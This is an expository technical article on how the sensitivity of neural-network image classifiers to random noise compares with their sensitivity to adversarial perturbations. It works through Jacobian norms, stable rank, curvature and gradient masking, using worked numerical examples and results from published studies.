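# Average-case and worst-case input sensitivity of neural networks

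## What input sensitivity means

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. Engineers measure it to find out whether a classifier will give the same answer for a clean photograph and a grainy one, or whether an attacker could change the answer by altering the photograph. Theorists also use it as a clue to how complicated a function the network has learned.

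The same network can look very stable or very unstable, depending on how its sensitivity is measured. Average-case sensitivity is the typical change in output over random perturbations of the input, while worst-case sensitivity is the largest change in output that any perturbation of a given size can cause. For example, random noise on every pixel of an image usually doesn't change the classification, but a much smaller change computed for that image can make it wrong. Most research on both kinds of sensitivity concerns image classifiers.

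### Classifiers and perturbations

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers and returns $K$ scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The input numbers are brightnesses, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so $d = 784$ and $K = 10$. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3{,}072$.

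The margin is the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of a competing class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin to the closest competitor is zero, so two classes tie for the highest score. A perturbation changes the prediction when it moves the input across that boundary.

Many classifiers also pass their scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as class probabilities. Softmax changes the slopes while preserving the ranking of the classes. When a classifier is nearly certain, its probabilities barely change even where its scores change fast. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the sensitivity of the probabilities because the sensitivity of the raw scores predicted accuracy on new images less well.

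A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of $d$ changes, one for each input number, and there are two common ways to measure its size. The Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The max norm is the size of the largest change. Perturbations with the same Euclidean length can have very different max norms. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a max norm of about 0.016 and a Euclidean length of about 0.87. Shifting one value by 0.87 gives the same Euclidean length but a max norm 55 times as large, and leaves a visible dot.

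The fraction 1/255 comes from how computers store images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two images differ by less than that at every pixel, there is no good reason to classify them differently.

### The discovery of 2013

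Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that accurate image classifiers can give nearly identical images different labels. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the shortest change, in Euclidean length, that would alter its label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. The change is an adversarial perturbation, and the length of the shortest one that alters a given input's label is the adversarial distance.

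On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel on average were enough to reduce accuracy to zero. For AlexNet, a network that classifies ordinary photographs, the average distortion needed was only 0.0065. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger per pixel than the MNIST changes, caused no errors in two of the MNIST networks. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole brightness range, left about half of the images correctly classified. Szegedy et al. pictured adversarial examples as lying around an image in "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

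Researchers still found the contrast in 2026. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) reports it in standard photograph classifiers, and *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports it in a large version of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text.

Even a linear classifier can be much more sensitive to worst-case changes than to random ones. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.1. Changing one value by 1/255 moves the score by 0.0004. Changing every value by 1/255, each in the direction that increases the score, raises it by 1.2, because the contributions add up. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. Both perturbations change every value by the same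 amount, but their effects differ by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of sum to argue that many inputs and a roughly linear response are enough to produce adversarial examples. This example doesn't show how far that argument applies to deep networks.

The two kinds of perturbation lead to two ways of training a network to be less sensitive. Both use the loss $L$, the number that measures how wrong the network's output is and that training tries to reduce. Noise training adds fresh random noise to the training inputs and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small:

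$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big].$$

Adversarial training searches, for each training input, for the perturbation within a size limit $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss as far as possible, and adjusts the parameters to make that highest loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

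Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the simplest form of noise training "corruption training" in *PRBench*. The two formulas differ only in that one takes an average over perturbations and the other takes a maximum. In practice, the search finds only an approximate maximum because nobody can check every perturbation. Goodfellow and his co-authors expected noise to be an inefficient substitute for the search because random noise has, on average, no component along any particular harmful direction, so many noisy training images are no harder for the network than the originals.

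### The Jacobian and its singular values

For a weighted sum the harmful direction is obvious, since the weights give it directly. A deep network has no single set of weights from input to output, but close to any one input it behaves almost like a set of weighted sums, and the input-output Jacobian $J$ holds their coefficients. It is a table with $K$ rows and $d$ columns. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is a slope, the rate at which score $i$ changes as input number $j$ changes:

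$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial x_j}, \qquad f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta \quad \text{for small } \delta.$$

A CIFAR-10 classifier has a table of 30,720 slopes at each image, and the table changes from one image to the next. The entries are hard to read individually, because what matters is how they combine. A toy classifier with two inputs and two scores is enough to show this. Suppose that its Jacobian at some input is

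$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 5.05 & 4.95 \\ -4.95 & -5.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both inputs rise by 0.01, the first score rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, so the change in output is 10 times as long as the change in input. If the first input rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01, both scores rise by 0.001, and the change in output is only a tenth as long as the change in input. The first direction has a hundred times the effect of the second, but this can't be seen from any single entry in the table, since all four have a size close to 5.

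The factors 10 and 0.1 are the singular values of this matrix. The corresponding input directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular and are its right singular vectors. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches, each by its own factor, and maps to perpendicular output directions. A perturbation that points between these directions is a sum of components along them, and the matrix stretches each component separately.

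The same example shows how slopes relate to predictions. If the two scores are 3 and 1, the classifier predicts the first class with a margin of 2. Lowering both inputs by 0.1 brings both scores to 2, which puts the input on the decision boundary, about 0.14 from where it started. No shorter perturbation reaches the boundary. Moving along (1, −1) never reaches it if the slopes stay constant, because both scores change by the same amount. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more inputs, and the shortest path to it is perpendicular. *DeepFool* (2015) used this observation to attack deep networks. The algorithm treats the network as linear at the current point, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

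In a real classifier, nearly all directions have little effect, like (1, −1). A matrix with ten rows has at most ten singular values above zero, so at a CIFAR-10 image, at least 3,062 of the 3,072 perpendicular directions leave all ten scores unchanged in the linear approximation. The network's hidden layers can output many more than ten numbers, so this limit doesn't apply to them. Yet *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports only about 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero for the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. This pattern is common but not universal. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) studied image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. It found that CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE concentrate their sensitivity in a few directions, while Barlow Twins spreads it evenly.

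### Three choices behind one word

To report a network's sensitivity as a single number, one must choose how to summarise it across perturbation directions, how to summarise it across inputs, and how large a perturbation to use.

At a given input, each direction has its own slope, and a sensitivity measure has to summarize these slopes in one number. The typical response to a random perturbation shows the effect of noise, while the largest response shows how much a successful search for the worst perturbation can change the output. In the toy example the two are close, at about 7 and 10 times the length of the perturbation, because a random direction in a plane usually has a good part of its length along (1, 1). With 3,072 inputs and a single direction of slope 10, the typical response drops to about 0.18 times the perturbation's length, while the largest stays at 10 times. Another summary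 is probabilistic robustness, which Zhang and colleagues set out to compare across training methods. It is the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution, regardless of how far the scores move.

Measuring a network's sensitivity also requires a summary across inputs, because the Jacobian is different at almost every input. Novak and colleagues illustrate this with the functions $x$ and $x^3 \sin x$. The second looks much more complicated over the whole number line, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is practically flat, while $x$ still has slope 1. Similarly, along closed paths through the space of possible images, their trained networks had much gentler slopes near the training images than far from them. A network's measured sensitivity therefore depends on whether the measurement covers test images, random points or every possible input.

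Writers use "average" for both an average over directions and an average over inputs, so the two are easy to confuse. Novak et al. use both. They compute a measure of the response to random noise at each test image, then average that measure over the images. A classifier's accuracy under attack depends on the worst perturbation that the attack finds at each image, but it is still an average over images. The Lipschitz constant over the whole domain involves no averaging, because it is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs, however unlike real images they may be. Szegedy et al. computed an upper bound on it using the largest singular value of each layer.

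Each average can hide sensitivity that the other would reveal. An average over directions can be small even if every image has one direction in which the network is highly sensitive. An average over inputs can be moderate even if the network is extremely sensitive at a few images. For example, if 99 images have a slope of 0.1 and one has a slope of 100, the mean is about 1.1, which is far from the slope at any of them.

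Perturbation size is the easiest choice to forget, because the Jacobian describes only the limit of very small perturbations. In networks built from piecewise-linear units, the Jacobian's linear description is exact within a small region around the input but changes abruptly at the region's edge, and a larger perturbation may cross many such edges. Measurements at two noise levels can therefore rank the same images in opposite orders. Malik and colleagues added random noise to ordinary images and adversarial examples, and measured how far CLIP's internal representation of each image moved. The representations of adversarial examples moved slightly less than those of ordinary images under weak noise, but considerably more under strong noise.

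## The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm at a single input

For small perturbations of one input, the singular values of the Jacobian determine both the typical and the largest change in output. We can also use them to work out how much of the gap between the effects of noise and attacks comes from the network and how much comes from the input dimension.

### The response to random noise

Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the singular values of $J$ at some input. Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the matching input directions and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the matching output directions, all of length 1. For a perturbation with components $a_k$ along the input directions, $\delta = \sum_k a_k v_k$, the change in output, as *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) writes it, is then

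$$J\delta = \sum_k a_k \sigma_k u_k, \qquad \|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_k a_k^2 \sigma_k^2.$$

The second formula follows from Pythagoras' theorem because the output directions are perpendicular. A perturbation's effect therefore depends on how its length splits among the coefficients $a_k$.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, to every input number. It has no preferred direction, so its component along each $v_k$ also has mean zero and variance $s^2$. The average of $a_k^2$ is $s^2$ for every $k$, and so

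$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = s^2 \sum_k \sigma_k^2 = s^2\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared entries. Novak and colleagues derive the formula from the entries. Each output changes by a sum of noise values weighted by entries of $J$. When that sum is squared, the products of different noise values average to zero because the values are independent, so only the terms with squared entries remain. For the toy classifier with singular values 10 and 0.1, both sums are 100.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each input typically changes its scores by about 0.1.

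To compare noise with an attack, the two perturbations should have the same length. Suppose that a perturbation has length $e$ and a completely random direction. Its squared coefficients add up to $e^2$ over all $d$ input directions, and no direction has an advantage, so each squared coefficient averages $e^2/d$. The mean squared change in output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \frac{e^2}{d}\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

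This agrees with the first formula, since Gaussian noise in $d$ coordinates has a length close to $s\sqrt{d}$. We take the root mean square change, $e\,\|J\|_F/\sqrt{d}$, as the typical response. If one singular value dominates, about 5% of random perturbations produce more than twice the typical response, whereas the response hardly varies from draw to draw if many singular values are similar.

### The worst perturbation

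An attacker chooses the coefficients instead of drawing them at random. The squared coefficients still have to add up to $e^2$, and each unit of squared length counts for at most $\sigma_1^2$ in the output:

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \sum_k a_k^2\sigma_k^2 \;\le\; \sigma_1^2 \sum_k a_k^2 = \sigma_1^2 e^2 .$$

The two sides are equal when the perturbation lies along $v_1$, so the largest possible change is $e\,\sigma_1$. The largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the spectral norm $\|J\|_2$.

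Power iteration finds $v_1$ with little computation. It starts from a random direction, multiplies it by $J$ and then by the transpose of $J$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along $v_k$ by $\sigma_k^2$, so the component with the largest singular value soon becomes much larger than the others. In the toy classifier, one round increases the first component 10,000-fold relative to the second. Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022), in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, perform both multiplications without constructing $J$, by passing the direction forwards and then backwards through the network with the on-off pattern of its units frozen. One round per training step was accurate enough for their purposes.

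In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) showed that an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient to push the scores away from their original values is a kind of power iteration on the Jacobian. In their experiments, adversarial perturbations aligned with the top singular vectors. The spectral norm is therefore relevant in practice, because common attacks find directions close to the one that attains it.

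Dividing the largest response by the typical one gives

$$\frac{e\,\|J\|_2}{e\,\|J\|_F/\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{r}}, \qquad r = \frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\|J\|_2^2}.$$

$r$ is the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the sensitivity. If five singular values are equal and the rest are zero, $r$ is 5. Small singular values hardly count, since one that is a tenth of the largest adds only 0.01. The stable rank is at least 1 and at most the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values. *MSign* (2026) uses the same relation for the weight matrix of a single layer, where the spectral norm grows as the stable rank shrinks if the Frobenius norm is fixed.

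The length $e$ and the overall steepness of the network both cancel out of the ratio. If training halves every slope at an input, it also halves the effects of both noise and attacks there, so the ratio stays the same.

### The numbers for CIFAR-10

The ten probabilities of a CIFAR-10 classifier always add up to 1, so under any perturbation the ten changes add up to zero. This leaves only nine independent ways for the output to change, and the rank of the Jacobian is at most 9. The stable rank lies between 1 and 9, which puts the ratio of worst to typical response between

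$$\sqrt{3072/9} \approx 18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{3072/1} \approx 55 .$$

These limits hold for every ten-class classifier of CIFAR-10 images, whatever its architecture or training, at every image where its Jacobian is not zero. Even in a network trained to resist attacks, the worst small perturbation has at least 18 times the effect of a typical one. For ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, usually processed at 224 by 224 pixels, the same calculation gives a range of about 12 to 388.

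It is tempting to explain the gap between noise and attacks by saying that the network has a small Frobenius norm and a large spectral norm. With few outputs, this is impossible. The squared Frobenius norm is a sum of at most nine terms, none larger than the squared spectral norm, so

$$\|J\|_2 \;\le\; \|J\|_F \;\le\; 3\,\|J\|_2 .$$

If the Frobenius norm at an image is 0.6, the spectral norm there is between 0.2 and 0.6. If the Frobenius norm at one image is more than three times as large as at another, the spectral norm is also larger at the first. So the two norms give nearly the same information at a single input. The large gap between the typical and worst-case responses comes from the division by $\sqrt{d}$ in the typical response, and $d$ is known before training.

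Novak and colleagues call the Frobenius norm a measure of average-case sensitivity. That is correct for the response to noise, but for a ten-class classifier the norm is also within a factor of 3 of the steepest slope at that image. Johansson and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on one norm or the other, and the mean CIFAR-10 accuracies were 90.20% and 90.21%. We would expect such similar accuracies if the penalties were on nearly the same quantity, although accuracy alone is weak evidence that they were.

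### Networks with many outputs

The two norms can differ much more when a network has many outputs. For example, two toy functions each take the 3,072 values of an image and return 3,072 numbers. The first returns the image unchanged. The second sums the input values, divides by 55.4, and returns the result in every output position.

The Jacobian of the first function has 3,072 singular values equal to 1. The Jacobian of the second has one singular value of 55.4, and the rest are zero. Both have a Frobenius norm of 55.4, the square root of 3,072, but their spectral norms are 1 and 55.4. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 produces a root mean square change of about 0.55 in both outputs. Raising every input value by 0.01, a perturbation of about the same length as the noise, also changes the first output by about 0.55 but changes the second by about 31. The mean squared response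 to noise doesn't distinguish the first function, which is equally sensitive in every direction, from the second, which is sensitive in only one.

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) describes the same two extremes for square weight matrices whose $M$ rows all have length 1. The Frobenius norm is always $\sqrt{M}$, while the spectral norm is 1 if the rows are perpendicular and $\sqrt{M}$ if they all point the same way. The Frobenius norm stays the same because it does not depend on the angles between the rows, which determine whether the responses of different outputs add up.

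Image denoisers, image encoders, language models and many hidden layers all have this much room for the two norms to differ. How much they differ in trained networks is less clear. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) studied several language models using a modified Jacobian, which treats a model's nonlinear parts as constants so that multiplying it by the input reproduces the output. In Llama 3.2 3B, which represents each piece of text by 3,072 numbers, the modified Jacobian from one input vector to the output vector is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The paper found that only a few of the modified Jacobian's singular values were large. This is only indirect evidence about sensitivity, because the modified Jacobian does not describe how the output responds to small changes in the input.

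*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effective rank of the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the scores of the roughly 50,000 words and word fragments that a language model can produce next. It is 57 for a Llama model and 139 for a Qwen model. The effective rank counts the singular values above some fraction of the largest, such as 1%. With that threshold, a singular value at 2% of the largest adds 1 to the effective rank but only 0.0004 to the stable rank. The stable rank could therefore be anywhere from just above 1 to about 57 for the Llama model and 139 for the Qwen model. The two norms could differ by a factor of up to about 8 in the Llama model and 12 in the Qwen model, far less than thousands of dimensions would allow.

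### Scores, probabilities, margins and losses

The norms also depend on which output they describe. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities $p$, and Sokolić and colleagues give the resulting relation between the two Jacobians:

$$J_{\text{prob}} = \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)\, J_{\text{score}} .$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a square matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When the scores change slightly, the probability of a class changes by that probability times the difference between the change in the class's score and the probability-weighted average change in all the scores. If all the scores rise by the same amount, no probability changes. Such a rise still counts as sensitivity in the Jacobian of the scores, even though it cannot affect the prediction.

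The toy classifier shows both effects of softmax. With scores of 3 and 1, its class probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The singular value of 0.1 belonged to a direction that raises both scores equally, so softmax reduces it to zero. The singular value of 10 shrinks to 2.1, because for two classes softmax multiplies differences between scores by $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 here. This factor peaks at 0.5 when the classes tie and falls to 0.002 when the classifier is 99.9% certain. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) likewise notes that a softmax layer with a spectral norm near zero may suppress perturbations that reach it.

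The margin and the loss are each a single number, so the Jacobian of either has one row and at most one nonzero singular value. Its Frobenius norm and spectral norm therefore both equal the length of the gradient, and average-case and worst-case sensitivity at an input differ only by a constant factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

| Output for a CIFAR-10 image | Highest possible rank | Worst response divided by typical response |
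|---|---|---|
| Ten scores | 10 | 17.5 to 55 |
| Ten probabilities | 9 | 18 to 55 |
| One margin, or the loss | 1 | 55 |
| Another image of the same size | 3,072 | 1 to 55 |

The margin is the output most closely tied to the prediction. Its slope can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$ times the spectral norm of the score Jacobian. Sokolić and colleagues use bounds like this to guarantee a minimum distance between a training image and the decision boundary.

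The size of the loss gradient depends on whether the prediction is correct. With two classes and the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the loss gradient is $1-p$ times as long as the margin gradient. This factor is 0.001 when the classifier is 99.9% certain and right, but 0.999 when it is equally certain and wrong. The probabilities have tiny slopes in both cases. Comparing two networks by their loss gradients therefore partly compares their confidence and accuracy.

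### A limit on each pixel

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the Euclidean length. Take a single output, such as the loss, with slopes $g_1, \dots, g_d$. If no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best attack is the one from the earlier weighted-sum example: it moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope. The largest change is therefore

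$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon} \sum_j g_j\delta_j = \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j| .$$

When the limit applies to each input value separately, the worst case depends on the sum of the absolute slopes. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves this as one case of a general rule that each way of measuring perturbations has a matching way of measuring the gradient. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the worst case depends on the gradient's Euclidean length. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the worst case depends only on the largest absolute slope, and the best attack changes a single value.

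The ratio of worst to typical response also changes. Under a Euclidean limit, it is always $\sqrt{d}$ for a single output. Under a per-pixel limit, the natural random counterpart again chooses the direction of each change by coin toss, and its root mean square effect is $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. The ratio is then the sum of the absolute slopes divided by that length, so it depends on how evenly the slopes are spread over the pixels. On CIFAR-10 it is 55 if all slopes have the same size and about 44 if they follow a bell curve. If only one pixel value matters, it is 1, because random noise then changes the output as much as an attack does.

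Measurements under the two limits are also hard to compare because the same change per pixel has a greater Euclidean length in an image with more pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore let the permitted Euclidean length grow with the square root of the number of pixels when comparing the two.

With several outputs, the corresponding measure is an operator norm, which is the largest size of $J\delta$ over all perturbations $\delta$ of size 1, where the two sizes may be measured with different norms. The spectral norm is the operator norm that uses Euclidean length for both. The other operator norms generally can't be computed from the singular values, and Roth and colleagues approximate them by repeatedly stepping in the direction that increases the output change fastest.

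### Small slopes close to a boundary

Slopes at an input can be very misleading about what happens a short distance away. Suppose a two-class classifier has an image at a distance of 0.02 from the decision boundary, and its margin falls steadily from 20 to zero along the way. The margin's slope is 1,000, and dividing 20 by 1,000 gives the correct distance. The probability of the predicted class at the image is about $1 - 2\times 10^{-9}$, and its slope is only about $2\times10^{-6}$. This slope is also correct, but extrapolating it would put the decision boundary, where the probability is one half, at a distance of about 240,000.

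Gradient masking occurs when tiny or erratic gradients prevent gradient-based attacks from finding nearby adversarial examples. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, warn that a network with small gradients can resist such attacks and still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who defeated several defences based on masked gradients by substituting approximate gradients for the missing ones.

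Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) report measurements that show this pattern in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They attacked a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 10,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. A ten-step attack that follows the loss gradient failed on only about 25 images (0.25%). The sum of the absolute slopes of the loss averaged 0.030 on these images and 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that uses several different losses and includes one method that needs no gradients, reduced the accuracy to zero, although the slopes alone suggested that the 25 images were extremely safe. The paper doesn't discuss masking in connection with these images, but saturated probabilities would explain the result.

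One simple precaution is to measure the slopes of the scores or margins, which don't flatten out as the classifier becomes more certain. Another is to run an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, the gradients probably understated the network's sensitivity.

### Curvature

Even a slope that softmax has not flattened describes only the first moment of a perturbation, because the slope itself can change along the way. The next term in the approximation accounts for this. For the loss,

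$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and the Hessian $H$ is a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns that contains the rates at which the slopes change. The Hessian has $d$ perpendicular directions of its own, its eigenvectors. The corresponding eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the curvatures along them. A positive eigenvalue means that the loss bends upwards along that direction, and a negative one means that it bends downwards.

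Random noise is as likely to go up a slope as down it, so the gradient term averages to zero. The curvature term does not. The noise has an average squared component of $s^2$ along each eigenvector, so the mean loss shifts by

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i = \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H .$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}\,H$, is the sum of the eigenvalues. Random perturbations of length $e$ shift the loss on average by $e^2/2$ times the average eigenvalue. An attacker can instead perturb the input by $e$ along the direction with the largest eigenvalue. This raises the loss by $e^2/2$ times that eigenvalue, plus any increase from the slope in that direction.

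The gap between the effects of noise and attacks can be even larger for curvature than for slope. If ten of the 3,072 eigenvalues are 100 and the rest are zero, the average is 0.33, and the largest is about 307 times that. If only one eigenvalue is nonzero, it is 3,072 times the average, compared with a factor of 55 for slopes. Positive and negative eigenvalues also cancel in the trace. If five eigenvalues are 100, five are −100 and the rest are zero, noise leaves the mean loss unchanged, but an attacker can still use directions with a curvature of 100. Slopes can't cancel this way in the Frobenius norm, because it squares them before adding them.

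Whether curvature matters in practice depends on the network and the size of the perturbation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from slopes alone closely matched the damage attacks did in their experiments. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a case where the slopes alone were a poor guide. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 4/255. A one-step attack, which uses only the slopes at the original image, reduced accuracy to 38.0%, while a 20-step attack, which recalculates the slopes after every step, reduced it to 0.2%. After further training on adversarial examples, the slopes at the original image were a much better guide to what an attack could do, and the same attacks left accuracies of 61.0% and 56.9%.

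Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained the change by measuring the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 test images. Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large, and the further training greatly reduced those few. For this measurement, they compared the gradients at two nearby points instead of using the exact Hessian, which would have been misleading because the scores of a piecewise-linear network bend only at the boundaries between its linear regions.

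They also derived how curvature brings adversarial examples closer. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that changes the prediction and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue. For two classes, and assuming that the approximation with slope and curvature holds, the adversarial distance is at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With a gradient of length 1 and $c = 1$, this minimum is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature. It falls to 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and to 0.25 when $\nu = 24$, even though the slope at the image stays the same. An attacker can reach the minimum when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. In the tested networks, these two directions were partly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.43 before the further training and 0.90 after it. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

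To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature. The penalty increased with the change in the loss gradient between a training image and a nearby point, which they chose by following the signs of the gradient. The training did not require the networks to classify adversarial examples. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255, a normally trained ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.0%, the network with the curvature penalty 36.3%, and an adversarially trained one 43.7%. The penalty also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.9% to 81.2%. A gradient-free attack on a larger network with the penalty did less damage than gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the robustness. The experiment is good evidence that reducing curvature can produce much of the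 robustness that adversarial training does.

Later results show that the slope and curvature of the loss at the original image are not enough to predict robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two robust ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture. The first was trained with a penalty on the loss gradient at clean images, and the second with adversarial training. The average length of the loss gradient was 0.31 in both, and the average spectral norm of the Hessian was 0.79 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Yet under AutoAttack the first kept an accuracy of 51.6% and the second 56.2%. The difference appeared only away from the clean images, where both the gradient and the curvature grew faster along the direction of an attack in the first network. They suggest that the penalty may have made the network smooth at exactly the images it trained on and less so around them. The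 gradient and curvature also vary widely between images, so the two networks may differ more at individual images than they do on average.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the decision boundary at points near 50 CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, which supports the earlier finding with a different measurement. The boundary was also much more curved along adversarial directions than along random ones, and the difference between normally and adversarially trained networks was smaller along random directions. Measuring only along random directions would therefore have underestimated both the boundary's curvature and how much adversarial training flattened it.

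## How much noise or how small an attack changes a prediction

The slopes at an input show how far a small perturbation moves the scores, but the prediction changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary. The worst-case measure of sensitivity to label changes is the adversarial distance $\rho$ from the input to the nearest point on the boundary. The average-case measure is the length at which random noise changes the label in a stated share of draws. How the two lengths compare depends on the shape of the boundary.

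### Random directions and a flat boundary

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat, and let $w$ be its normal, the unit vector that points straight at it from the image. A step of length $t$ along another unit vector $v$ brings the image closer to the boundary by $t\,(v\cdot w)$, the component of the step along the normal. The image reaches the boundary when this component equals $\rho$, which gives

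$$t = \frac{\rho}{v\cdot w}.$$

An attacker who chooses $v = w$ needs a length of only $\rho$. The squared component of a random unit vector along $w$, or any other fixed direction, averages $1/d$. The component is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so a random direction typically needs a length of about $\sqrt d\,\rho$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 55 times the adversarial distance.

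Individual directions vary a lot around this figure. In high dimensions, $\sqrt d\,(v\cdot w)$ is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. If the image can move both ways along a random line, half of the lines reach the boundary within 82 adversarial distances on CIFAR-10, and 1% reach it within 22. Lines almost parallel to the boundary are common enough to make the mean distance infinite, so theorems about random noise are stated for a given fraction of random draws instead of for the mean.

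Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the first such theorem. Let $D_q$ be the greatest noise length at which at most a share $q$ of random directions changes the label. For a linear classifier with two classes and any $q$ below 1/12,

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\rho}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/q)}} \;\le\; D_q \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt d\,\rho}{\sqrt{1-12q}} .$$

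For $q = 1\%$, the limits are $0.31\sqrt d\,\rho$ and $1.07\sqrt d\,\rho$, and the exact value, calculated from the bell curve, is about $0.43\sqrt d\,\rho$. The noise can be longer than the smallest attack only if some label changes are acceptable. With $q = 0$, it can be no longer than $\rho$, because one of the possible directions points straight at the boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues measured both lengths for classifiers that tell handwritten fours from fives, using MNIST images rescaled to a Euclidean length of 1. For a linear classifier, the average adversarial distance was 0.08, and noise had to be 0.97 long, almost as long as the images, to change 1% of labels. The ratio is 12, which matches $0.43\sqrt{784}$. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, based on polynomials of degree 2 and 3, had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5, so moderate curvature hardly affected the ratio.

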